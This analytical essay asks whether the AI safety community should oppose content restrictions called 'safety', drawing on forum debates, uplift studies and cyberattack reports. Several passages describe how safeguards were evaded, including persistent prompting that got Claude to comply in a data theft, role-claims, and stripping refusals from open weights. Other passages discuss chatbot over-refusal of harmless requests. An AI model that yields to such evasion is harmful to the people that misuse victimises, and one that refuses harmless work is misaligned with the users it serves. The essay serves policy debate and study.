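# Should the AI Safety Community Oppose Content Restrictions Made in the Name of Safety?

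## The dispute and the terms it depends on

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit what those models will say and which tasks they will help with. Any such limit is a content restriction, whether it blocks instructions for making nerve gas or keeps a chatbot out of party politics. Companies often describe these limits as safety measures, but the AI safety community uses "safety" to mean preventing catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, such as a mass-casualty attack or the loss of human control over AI systems. The community consists of the researchers, organisations and writers whose main concern is harm of this kind. It is an open question whether they should defend content restrictions, oppose them or leave the subject alone.

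A short exchange on LessWrong, a forum popular with the AI safety community, contains the two opposed answers. It took place under *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, a post by a user who had grown tired of Anthropic's model, Claude. The user brainstormed with both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and complained that when a conversation drifted from mainstream science towards pseudoscience, Claude would stop engaging or claim not to understand, and might then answer the same question in a new window. The user calls this "epistemic paternalism", but exempts limits on help with violence and crime, which they consider necessary.

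One commenter went much further, arguing that by tying cautious AI development to censorship, the industry was alienating part of the public that includes "many well-off, highly-capable engineers". The commenter predicted that some of them would take "concrete actions to weaken the U.S. industrial monopoly on frontier LLMs" by advancing open-source models or supporting Chinese ones, which the commenter expected to be clearer about what they will and won't engage with. Pushing back would therefore, in the commenter's view, be one of the "highest-alpha" things the AI safety community could do (alpha is an investor's term for returns above the market's).

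Another commenter replied that the restrictions are necessary because without them a model could explain to terrorists in detail how to produce chemical or biological weapons, and because some chatbots had already driven people to suicide or induced psychosis. This commenter also thought it unwise to support Chinese models while the two countries are heading for a race. The critic answered that withholding weapons instructions is different from censorship, and that the prediction about engineers was a claim about what will happen, not what should.

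This exchange comes from a comment thread, and neither commenter gives a figure or names an engineer who has switched. It is useful because the critic's two sentences condense a long causal argument, and most of its steps can be tested.

### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, with the unstated steps supplied, the critic's argument runs:

1. Companies present speech restrictions, meaning limits meant to avoid offensive, partisan, sexual or embarrassing output, as safety.
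2. Capable engineers resent this.
3. Some of them act on the resentment by building or adopting Chinese models or open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter.
4. Their doing so reduces the lead of the frontier companies, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
5. A smaller lead is bad for safety, or at the least the resentment costs the AI safety community allies.
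6. Public opposition to speech restrictions by that community would change this.

The first four are empirical. Companies' own documents record what they call their restrictions. Surveys could establish whether engineers resent the practice. Download counts, spending and job moves are evidence of whether they act on that resentment by defecting, which means moving work, money or support from frontier companies to open-weight or Chinese models. One measure of the lead is the open-weight lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. A shrinking lag would not be enough to vindicate the critic, because people also build and adopt open models because they are cheap or to keep control of their data. The critic would have to show how much of the shrinkage resentment caused.

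The claim about safety in the fifth premise is harder to test. It is partly a forecast about how companies behave when a rival is close behind, and partly a judgement about which company it would be better to have in the lead. The sixth premise is a prediction about influence that could come true in two ways. The AI safety community might persuade companies to drop speech restrictions, or it might persuade engineers that it never supported them, which would be much easier. "Highest-alpha" is a stronger claim than either premise because it ranks this campaign above nearly everything else the community could do, but the critic doesn't compare the campaign with any alternatives.

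The fifth premise also joins two claims with an "or". The claim about the lead depends on every step before it. The claim about allies requires only that companies mix the two kinds of restriction and that people resent it, so it would hold even if no engineer ever downloaded a Chinese model. In the follow-up comment, the critic relies on the claim about allies, saying that conflating weapons blocks with rules against giving offence "unnecessarily politicizes the former" and makes people less likely to band together to get such blocks. This argument is more modest and, on its face, easier to defend.

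The first steps have some support at the outset, in evidence that speech restrictions have been linked to safety. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's published guidelines steered ChatGPT away from controversy, or towards factual answers instead of opinions. In February 2024 the artist Mike Lacher and his colleagues were promoting Goody-2, a parody chatbot that gave self-righteous answers to everything. Lacher told reporters, in remarks carried by Slashdot, that it showed the AI industry's approach to safety when embraced without reservations. The joke works only if the audience already equates prissiness with safety, but this doesn't establish whether companies taught the audience to think so.

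There is at least one clear example of resentment among engineers. Kerem Göksel, who builds language models and used to do so at Microsoft, wrote *AI Alignment Is Censorship* with the censorship researcher Mona Wang. They argue that all alignment, the training of models to behave as their developers intend, is censorship. They regard the debate about existential risk as a distraction from the power of the companies, and they want support for models with open data as well as open weights. Their position fits the critic's prediction about lost allies rather well, but it fits the prediction about China badly, because they object to the refusals of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on the same grounds.

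The original post is weaker evidence than it looks. Its author switched from Claude to ChatGPT, which also comes from an American frontier company, and kept Claude for routine tasks. Another LessWrong user tried to reproduce the problem by moving a conversation from growing peppers to astrology and why the chemist Kary Mullis believed in it. Claude volunteered a passage on why astrology doesn't work, dropped it when the user expressed no interest in its opinion, and went on to suggest what Mullis might really have noticed. The post's author replied that nobody should have to find the right wording. That's a fair objection, but two users with opposite experiences of one product tell us little about engineers in general.

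### Where companies apply restrictions

In *Position*, a paper on how governments and owners could use safety techniques for censorship, Ball and Hackemann (2026) distinguish three stages at which a developer can control a model. Control over who may use the model is a fourth kind. The differences matter for the argument about open-weight models because some of these controls are part of the model and others are not.

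The earliest is the training data, which the developer filters before training begins, either by crude means such as blocking certain websites and counting dirty words, or by having another model judge each page. A model cannot produce information that was missing from its training data unless somebody supplies it later, in further training or in the request itself. This makes filtering the most fundamental of the controls. It is also the most expensive to revise, because a significant change requires retraining the model from scratch.

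The next stage is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a common version, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model until it produces answers that score well. Other versions, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, use written principles instead of human judges. If the preferred response to a request for a bomb recipe is a refusal, the model learns to refuse, and the same method can teach it to refuse anything else. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline. According to Ball and Hackemann, about half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. So Chinese models are restricted too, and the critic's claim that they will be "cut-and-dry" can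 hold only if it means that their forbidden subjects are predictable and seldom come up in an engineer's work.

Fine-tuned refusals are often easy to get around. Wang and Göksel give the example of a user who wants to break into a house and tells the model that he is the landlord. Companies therefore add controls that operate while the model is running. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions, usually hidden, that the company places ahead of the user's words. Another is the classifier, a separate model that inspects requests or answers and triggers either a block or a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Journalists at the Financial Times probably saw such a classifier at work when the Chinese model Yi-large completed an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal. These controls are cheap and a company can change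 them in an afternoon, but they leave the information stored in the model unchanged.

Finally, a company can restrict access by customer. It can verify users, for example by checking an identity document or an employer, and give the full model only to those it approves. It can also limit a release to chosen clients. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about government pressure on AI companies, quotes a press report that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of enterprise customers, after a request from the Trump administration.

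### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to text. When someone uses a closed model, their request goes to the company's servers, where the company adds the system prompt, the classifiers and the customer checks to the model. These protections aren't in the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine gets the model without them and doesn't have to bypass them.

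Refusals from fine-tuning do come with the download, because fine-tuning changes the weights. But Ball and Hackemann note that further training, which the new owner can do, can remove what earlier fine-tuning put in. Gaps left by data filtering last longest, though an owner who has the missing material can try to train it back in. A developer that publishes weights therefore keeps only the controls inside the model, and those only restrict people who don't bother to remove them. This is a large part of why open weights appeal to engineers tired of refusals, and why they concern people who worry about weapons.

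The critic wrote "open source", which is a stronger term than "open weight". Most open-weight developers publish the weights but not the training data, and this affects who can use their models commercially. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, as saying that many companies cannot use Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own hardware, because the models come from China. Without access to the training data, a buyer cannot rule out that the model would insert a backdoor into the code it writes. Resentment may be enough to move a hobbyist to a Chinese model, but an engineer at one of these companies would also have to convince their employer.

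Some open-weight models are American. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and an engineer who left ChatGPT for Llama took business from a closed American company without weakening the American position. The critic's phrase "U.S. industrial monopoly" conflates the position of closed American companies with that of the United States. "Lead" is also more accurate than "monopoly", since Ball and Hackemann describe a market that a handful of companies dominate, mainly in the United States and China.

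### Speech restrictions and capability restrictions

Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt, which Wang and Göksel reproduce, to refuse general requests about voting procedures in the United States, including registration and polling places. This is a speech restriction, because knowing where to vote doesn't help anyone do something dangerous. OpenAI probably wanted to avoid errors and accusations of partisanship. A capability restriction withholds help with a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. The critic gives the example of a second model that detects and blocks instructions for producing chemical weapons.

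The two kinds of restriction use the same methods, although the critic contrasted that classifier with fine-tuning a model to avoid offending some group. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse bomb recipes, and the filter on Yi-large apparently caught political speech. The two kinds differ in the harm that the developer means to prevent, which an outsider has to infer.

Much of the quarrel on LessWrong comes from different uses of the word "censorship". The defender applied it to every restriction, including blocks on weapons content, and concluded that censorship is necessary. The critic used it only for speech restrictions and had never objected to blocks on weapons content. Wang and Göksel use the word broadly, as the defender does, for any case where a state or company deliberately keeps some content out of an information system. They grant that this isn't always objectionable, so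 under the broad definition, calling a measure censorship doesn't determine whether to oppose it. Ball and Hackemann also start from a broad definition, but they reserve "misuse" for cases that violate human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users, and they hold that safeguards remain necessary to prevent serious harm.

Some cases fit neither kind well. The defender's second example, the chatbot that drives a user to suicide, involves no dangerous skill that the user lacked, and the harm is far worse than embarrassment. Other restrictions are capability restrictions in form but protect against very little. Wang and Göksel observe that ChatGPT would refuse a question about picking locks while Instagram users freely shared diagrams showing how. The harm such a restriction prevents depends on uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful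 task over what other sources allow. The uplift for lock-picking must be close to zero.

Over-refusal occurs when a model or its classifiers refuse or downgrade a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A biology student whose question triggers a weapons filter has run into a capability restriction applied by mistake, but the student may not be able to tell it from a speech restriction imposed out of squeamishness. This is a problem for the critic's remedy, because if engineers are angry mainly about over-refusals, they would still have that grievance even if the AI safety community got every speech restriction in the industry removed.

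## The case for opposing content restrictions that are called safety

The strongest argument for opposing these restrictions is the critic's more modest claim that the AI safety community loses allies when they are called "safety". This claim doesn't depend on a prediction about China. The community uses the same word when it asks governments and engineers to take catastrophic risk seriously. On this view, the community would lose little by disowning speech restrictions, because they do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so even modest damage to its reputation would be reason enough to disown them.

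### The essay of 2022

The critic on LessWrong was repeating an argument that Yitz, an artist and writer who makes video games, had made there in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*. The post was well received. Only four posts have a higher score on LessWrong's *Censorship* page, which lists posts on the subject.

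The essay opens with a company that advertises its new image generator as creative freedom, then blocks a harmless request with a warning about account suspension. Yitz suspects that such companies are protecting themselves from liability. He argues that they reveal enough about their models for others to build copies within months, so a block only delays any harm and shifts the blame to whoever makes the copy. A company that saw real danger, he argues, would not release the model at all. That conclusion is too strong, because a company can reasonably think that a model is worth releasing and that some of its uses are worth blocking. Delaying access to a weapon by some months may also be worthwhile.

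Yitz then gives three arguments against the practice. One is that censors have a poor record. The Hays Code, Hollywood's old moral rules, kept film-makers from making anti-Nazi films, and at least one Chinese image generator rejects prompts containing the word "democracy". Yitz expects rules against sexual material to fall hardest on feminist and queer work and on coverage of war.

Yitz also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter objected that none of this shows why it is bad to stop a model from using slurs or threatening people. The commenter said violent output was a real abuse, since pranksters had recently got a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 to make violent threats. Yitz replied that filters can't measure violence directly, so they rely on proxies, and people adapt to the proxies. TikTok users, for example, swapped sensitive words for similar-sounding ones,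 which made videos on sex education and pandemic preparedness harder to find. The commenter answered that misjudging a model's output does much less harm than misjudging a person's speech. Yitz agreed, and said the argument was mainly useful for predicting how outsiders would react.

The essay also argues that hiding outputs creates an illusion of safety. A model that can produce something harmful is misaligned even if a filter keeps users from seeing it, and serious faults may go uncorrected because nobody sees the cases that would reveal them. But developers can inspect their own models' unfiltered outputs, so this is mainly a problem for outside researchers, who can examine only the filtered product. Commenters who knew the field were not persuaded. One said that people working on existential risk already assume that filtering outputs won't solve it. Another doubted that filters reassure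 anybody and thought that a model so easily restricted was unlikely to be the dangerous one.

The remaining argument is that calling content restrictions "safety" can damage the AI safety community's credibility. Many outsiders saw OpenAI as the face of AI safety, and Yitz points out that its best-known safety measures were the staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, and a ban on using the image generator DALL-E to create or edit photorealistic faces. Whether or not these were good measures, OpenAI marketed them as safety and risk reduction. Yitz compares this to "hygiene theater" in the Covid pandemic, the showy precautions that somewhat damaged the credibility of public health authorities. People in the open-source movement who might have worked with the AI safety community would dismiss it instead, and some would work against it.

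### How good the evidence was

Yitz's evidence for this damage was a handful of tweets, picked more or less at random from a search for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Commenters pointed out that all had fewer than a thousand likes, and one claimed to find two opposing tweets for each one Yitz quoted. A defender compared the tweets to a barometer, which people use to predict storms whether or not they care how it works. But barometers are calibrated against the weather, and nobody had checked whether these tweets reflected what engineers in general thought.

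The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also thought the essay was wrong about the cause, and that content restrictions had probably contributed little to any bad reputation the AI safety community had. Researchers in AI ethics, who study discrimination and other present harms, had been quarrelling with the community for years before anyone blocked a prompt. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and vocal critic of the community, had far more followers than any of those tweets would reach.

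On LessWrong, another commenter asked exactly whom the argument was about. It seemed to apply only to people who understood both kinds of safety work, disliked one, sympathised with the other and still confused them, and there are probably few such people. The argument works better for people who have never looked into existential risk and never will, because they know "safety" as a chatbot scolding them. These people are hard to count because they don't explain their views on LessWrong.

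One reader made the point in partisan terms, arguing that tens of millions of conservatives, centrists and libertarians would see AI safety as automated left-wing censorship. Yitz agreed that the mismatch existed but disputed this explanation, because the left is just as annoyed when a filter blocks sex education or queer topics. People disagree widely about what should be blocked, so nearly any speech restriction will offend somebody.

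The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10 to 20 per cent, raised a more authoritative version of the worry soon after ChatGPT's release. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he wrote that companies were using alignment techniques to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that frustrated users might come to equate alignment with inoffensiveness and turn against the whole project. Christiano distinguishes the ability to control a model's behaviour from the choice of how it should behave. As an alignment researcher, he takes no position on whether a model should write sexual content or discuss politics. He wants to push only for developers not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. Christiano's position is milder than Yitz's, since he asks people not to blame alignment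 for corporate policy but doesn't ask companies to change that policy.

### Blocking the user or changing the model

Yitz distinguishes "front-end" from "back-end" censorship. Front-end censorship denies a request that the model could fulfil. It includes classifiers and, on a strict reading, refusals from fine-tuning, because the model still has the ability. Back-end censorship prevents the ability from forming, mainly by leaving material out of the training data. Yitz advises companies to keep front-end blocking to a minimum and to prefer back-end methods where they must restrict something, because a model that never learned to draw sexual images will feel less oppressive than one that rejects the user's words.

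The case of Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests otherwise. According to a comment under Christiano's essay, Stability AI delayed this image generator to retrain it on data without sexual material. The filter seems to have also removed a large share of the ordinary pictures of people, and the new model drew humans worse. A strong backlash followed, and many users began to think they would have to train their own models. The commenter knew of one person who had bought a machine with four A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, because of the incident. This is a single anecdote, but the critic predicts this kind of behaviour, and back-end censorship set it off.

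One LessWrong commenter also raised an objection of principle, accusing Yitz of giving tactical advice on getting censorship past people without their noticing. The commenter wanted restrictions to be blatant instead, so that users know nobody is deceiving them. This is a good objection, because an engineer can see a refusal and complain about it, while a gap in the training data looks like ordinary incompetence.

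It also fits the essay's best recommendation, which is that companies should say so when they restrict content to avoid liability. "We can't do this because we'd get sued" offends people less than a claim to know what is good for them, and Yitz thinks it is often the better framing even when the company believes that claim. The company could keep all its restrictions, and people who resented them would blame the real cause. A reader of Christiano's essay similarly asked OpenAI to tell users prominently that ChatGPT is aligned to raters OpenAI selected, so that they could be angry at OpenAI rather than at the idea of steering a model.

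### The objection that nobody is confused

Yitz and Christiano both assume that people who blame AI safety for speech restrictions are mistaken, but some critics disagree. In a LessWrong thread on the subject, one commenter observed that Claude refuses to write a sexy story or explain how to make a plague, and gives the same justification for both. The commenter thought Anthropic probably used similar techniques and teams for both kinds of refusal, so the public had noticed a real connection. To win over people who hate corporate censorship, the AI safety community would have to stop helping with it or show that the tradeoff is worthwhile.

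Another participant replied that the people who do the detailed censorship work at AI companies mostly do not work on existential safety, although safety teams concerned with existential risk did develop fine-tuning on human preferences. The first commenter conceded part of the point but still supposed that companies had used the practical results of alignment research mainly for censorship.

*The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, similarly complains that alignment work in practice solves the old problem of building a product that people will pay for. Another online commenter argued that without alignment techniques, ChatGPT might have behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that trolls coaxed into racist tweets, and few customers or investors would have wanted it. If that is right, inoffensive models have sped up the AI race, and people who want to slow it have a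 reason, independent of reputation, to dislike speech restrictions.

The best reply is that working on content restrictions teaches researchers how to control models. Getting a model to reliably avoid sexual images is a small instance of getting it to reliably avoid anything, an argument one LessWrong user recalled hearing from a manager on OpenAI's safety team. Stephen Casper, too, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications*, shares Christiano's worry about a backlash but denies that existential safety work is separate from work on present systems. This justifies the research but not imposing the results on users, as another commenter pointed out under Yitz's essay.

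### Changing the name

If the problem is the word "safety", the AI safety community could use a different one, and Yitz recommended more specialised terms. *Alignment and safety part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, describes several earlier attempts to change terms. Around 2015, researchers worried about extinction adopted "AI safety". The author thinks they did so to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked, but it also diluted the term. Some then promoted "existential safety" to undo this, while others used "alignment" for the specific problem of a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goals.

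The meanings of both "AI safety" and "alignment" have shifted. "AI safety" is again common shorthand for existential safety, though people also use it for much else. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same author, explains that people working on AI safety now use "alignment" in several senses as well. A researcher recently told the author that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

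Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, tried the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which no company would want to borrow. *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, a guide entry, defines it as a facetious term for the project of preventing AI from exterminating humanity. Its users felt that the other names kept coming to mean smaller risks. The joke helped the term keep its meaning but also limited its spread. One LessWrong commenter found the word too ridiculous to catch on. A critic of the movement complained that Yudkowsky's campaign had left it without any name that its members endorsed, so outsiders who wrote "AI safety" were corrected but had no accepted alternative.

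The term "security" has done better. Some LessWrong users favoured it because it suggests an adversary and carries more prestige. Some organisations have since adopted it, partly because the Trump administration had used the association of "safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss a wide range of concerns. Even so, *Alignment and safety part one* concludes that the confusion hasn't harmed the discussion too badly. This weakens the critic's case somewhat, because it comes from someone with every reason to notice the damage.

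### Who mixed up the two meanings

What gets called AI safety affects who is heard. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that the boundaries of a discipline affect which researchers count as experts and take part in political discussions. This helps explain why people accuse each other of moving the boundaries on purpose.

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) collected several of these accusations shortly after Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as Black. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He guessed that people in the field of AI bias were broadening the meaning of "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Mike Solana, a venture capitalist who often criticises content moderation, also thought the confusion was deliberate and blamed people "obsessed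 with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). An attendee at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee feared that if the term covered both content moderation and bioweapons, conservatives would come to see it as "woke AI".

A commenter in the LessWrong thread made the reverse charge, that people worried about existential risk encouraged the confusion because it won them political capital with the left. The commenter gave four examples: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had tried to argue that near-term and long-term harms were the same; an introductory course had listed about a dozen left-wing concerns before it reached AI takeover; the American executive order on AI had mixed discrimination with catastrophe; and safety staff at OpenAI had gained influence inside the company by equating existential safety with protecting the brand. The commenter offered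 links on request but gave none, and the motive is hard to verify. The history of the term offers some support, since on that account people in the field deliberately broadened "safety" to gain legitimacy, although they meant it to cover harms like car crashes rather than offensive jokes.

A participant in the same thread gave a more innocent explanation for part of it. Researchers can't run experiments on superintelligence, so they test something similar on a small model and mention the long-term danger to explain why the test matters. Meanwhile, social media companies already had "trust and safety" departments, which dealt with pornography and racism. When these companies and their former employees built chatbots, they may have kept using the word "safety" in that sense.

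The AI safety community's claim to the word "safety" is disputed. Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on an AI bill of rights, told Albergotti that academic researchers and trust and safety teams had always used the word broadly, and that the British institute was the one narrowing it. Bias is plainly a matter of safety for someone the police arrest because of a biased system. The community can ask companies to specify which harm they mean, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group focused on existential risk, suggested, but it is in a weaker position to tell everyone else that they are misusing the word.

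### People who turned away, and what the public thinks

Comments on Christiano's essay show that the kind of person in the critic's argument exists. One reader complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Another went further, arguing that AI developers don't share this reader's values, so an AI aligned to them will certainly not do what the reader wants, while a misaligned one might. This reader has rejected the field's central aim because of who controls it. Christiano replied that people who don't share your values can still build products you like.

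Other accounts fit less well. One commenter, writing after GPT-4 came out in 2023, had liked AI safety when it meant research on alignment and on how models work, but soured on it when it came to mean "fear and opposition to progress", such as opposition to open source and to competition. Dropping speech restrictions would not address this objection, which is to policies that many in the AI safety community actually support. A LessWrong user also reported, as a rumour, that employees at well-funded companies behind the frontier grow mildly disillusioned when colleagues make a huge fuss over a possible jailbreak of some minor model. These employees would be reacting to a misplaced, or at least disproportionate, capability restriction.

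Such remarks don't show how common any of these attitudes is, and no one seems to have surveyed engineers or the public in 2025 or 2026 about what they take "AI safety" to mean. The closest survey is Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a poll of more than 10,000 Americans taken between April and August of that year. Only 19 per cent trusted AI to be safe. When asked to describe in their own words how it was unsafe, 21 per cent chiefly mentioned false output, 14 per cent malicious use, 8 per cent AI becoming autonomous and 7 per cent bias. Distrust hardly varied by party, at 66 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans. This is mild evidence that "safe" had not become a partisan word when applied to AI, though people can distrust AI and still despise the movement that calls itself AI safety.

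*Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes experiments in which the public generally liked specific causes such as AI safety better than broader ideas such as effective altruism. So the name "AI safety" had not become toxic to the public at large. But the critic's claim is about highly capable engineers, who could feel quite differently without having much effect on a national average.

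If the AI safety community disowned all near-term concerns to protect its name, it could also lose its most persuasive material. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when the message is about harms closer to everyday life. It reports that message tests on 1,063 respondents support this. But those harms are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and the community could keep talking about them while disowning rules against rude jokes. Mental health is harder to separate from content restrictions, because protecting a suicidal user may require a chatbot to refuse a conversation that another adult would resent being denied.

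## The case that restrictions are a necessary cost

A defender of content restrictions can concede that they annoy engineers and blur the meaning of "safety", and still think they are worth having because they prevent serious harm. Whether they do depends on how much a model would help someone cause harm without them, how well they stop people determined to bypass them, and whether those people can download another model instead. The critic on LessWrong accepts blocks on weapons instructions, so the disagreement is about what else should be restricted. The evidence is much better for some harms than for others.

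### Biological and chemical weapons

The largest experiment on whether chatbots help novices with this kind of laboratory work found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

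The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial suggests roughly how much a classifier would have withheld from these novices, which was little help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

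The AI group did make somewhat more progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model to combine several weak results into one estimate with a range of uncertainty. The estimated success rate on a typical task with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small hindrance and a doubling, though the estimated odds that AI helped were about six to one.

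The null result counts for less because the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work was far harder than they expected. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

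The models in the trial are also old. In June 2026 Anthropic released a much stronger one as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, the same model with added restrictions, for everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with them, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold, which means the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of either kind. Anthropic calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

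The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a planning exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is impressive, but there were only six teams, all of them had the model, and nobody measured the time saved.

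Other tests produced less alarming results. Five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model invented citations, made optimistic plans that it later had to retract, and sometimes noticed a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work. In September 2026, it reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and says it holds that verdict "with some uncertainty". The company is assessing its own product, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urges it to commission independent risk assessments and run more tests with human participants.

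The trial and the system card contradict each other less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues studied novices doing laboratory work, while Anthropic is most concerned about trained teams, who can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in expertise is one reason AI has helped researchers more than it helped their participants. But their other main lesson, that models do better on written tests than at helping people in the laboratory, also applies to Anthropic's exercises. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Biology restrictions probably withheld little from novices in 2025 and may withhold a good deal from trained people now. They matter most for trained people without state backing, since Anthropic concedes that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted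 model anyway, for example by stealing the weights.

Anthropic's two-form release also counters Yitz's claim that a company that saw real danger would not release a model at all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost every biology question at launch, knowing this would frustrate people with harmless questions, because it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Some of that frustration is unavoidable because medicine and weapons share methods. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A filter broad enough to stop a careful attacker who disguises the work as ordinary research will therefore also block some ordinary research.

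### Cyberattacks

Defenders of restrictions can point to actual victims in computer security, whereas in biology they have to argue from exercises and forecasts. Models' hacking ability is also easier to measure, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the best models could do tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience in 2023, and some tasks that normally require ten years or more in 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. The simulated networks have no defenders who fight back, so the results probably overstate what a model could do against a well-protected company.

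Attackers don't need the best models, as a recent espionage campaign showed. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a group that the company links to China used DeepSeek's model, another commercial model and ARTEX, software that gives a language model hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October 2026, with confirmed activity inside nine of them. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* adds that 19 of the targets were American organisations, some in the nuclear and pharmaceutical sectors.

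The AI agents made the hacking faster and broader, but the techniques were familiar. A human operator still chose the targets and stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The agents could pursue several routes at once and switch when one failed, which probably let one operator attack far more organisations than before. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google analyst who sees no evidence yet of hacking without any human in charge.

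The campaign doesn't show that the group chose DeepSeek to avoid refusals, so it isn't a clear demonstration of what happens without American-style restrictions. CrowdStrike couldn't identify the second model, and iTnews reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Price is another possible reason for choosing DeepSeek. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At the advertised prices AISI used for its own tests, that many tokens would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and nearly $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is crude, because the campaign may have used another DeepSeek version and a different mix of tokens, but a gap that large would still be a strong reason to choose DeepSeek.

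Restrictions on closed models have also failed. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) describes a theft of 195 million identities from Mexican government systems. Claude refused at first, then complied after the hackers sent more than 1,000 prompts. The security firm that found the breach reported that the hackers also used ChatGPT when Claude caused problems, but OpenAI says its models refused their prohibited requests. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a case that looks more like uplift to a novice, in which a young man used vague, misspelt instructions to get data from at least 14 companies. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike found four groups that had got past the safeguards of Claude and DeepSeek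 models between May and August 2026.

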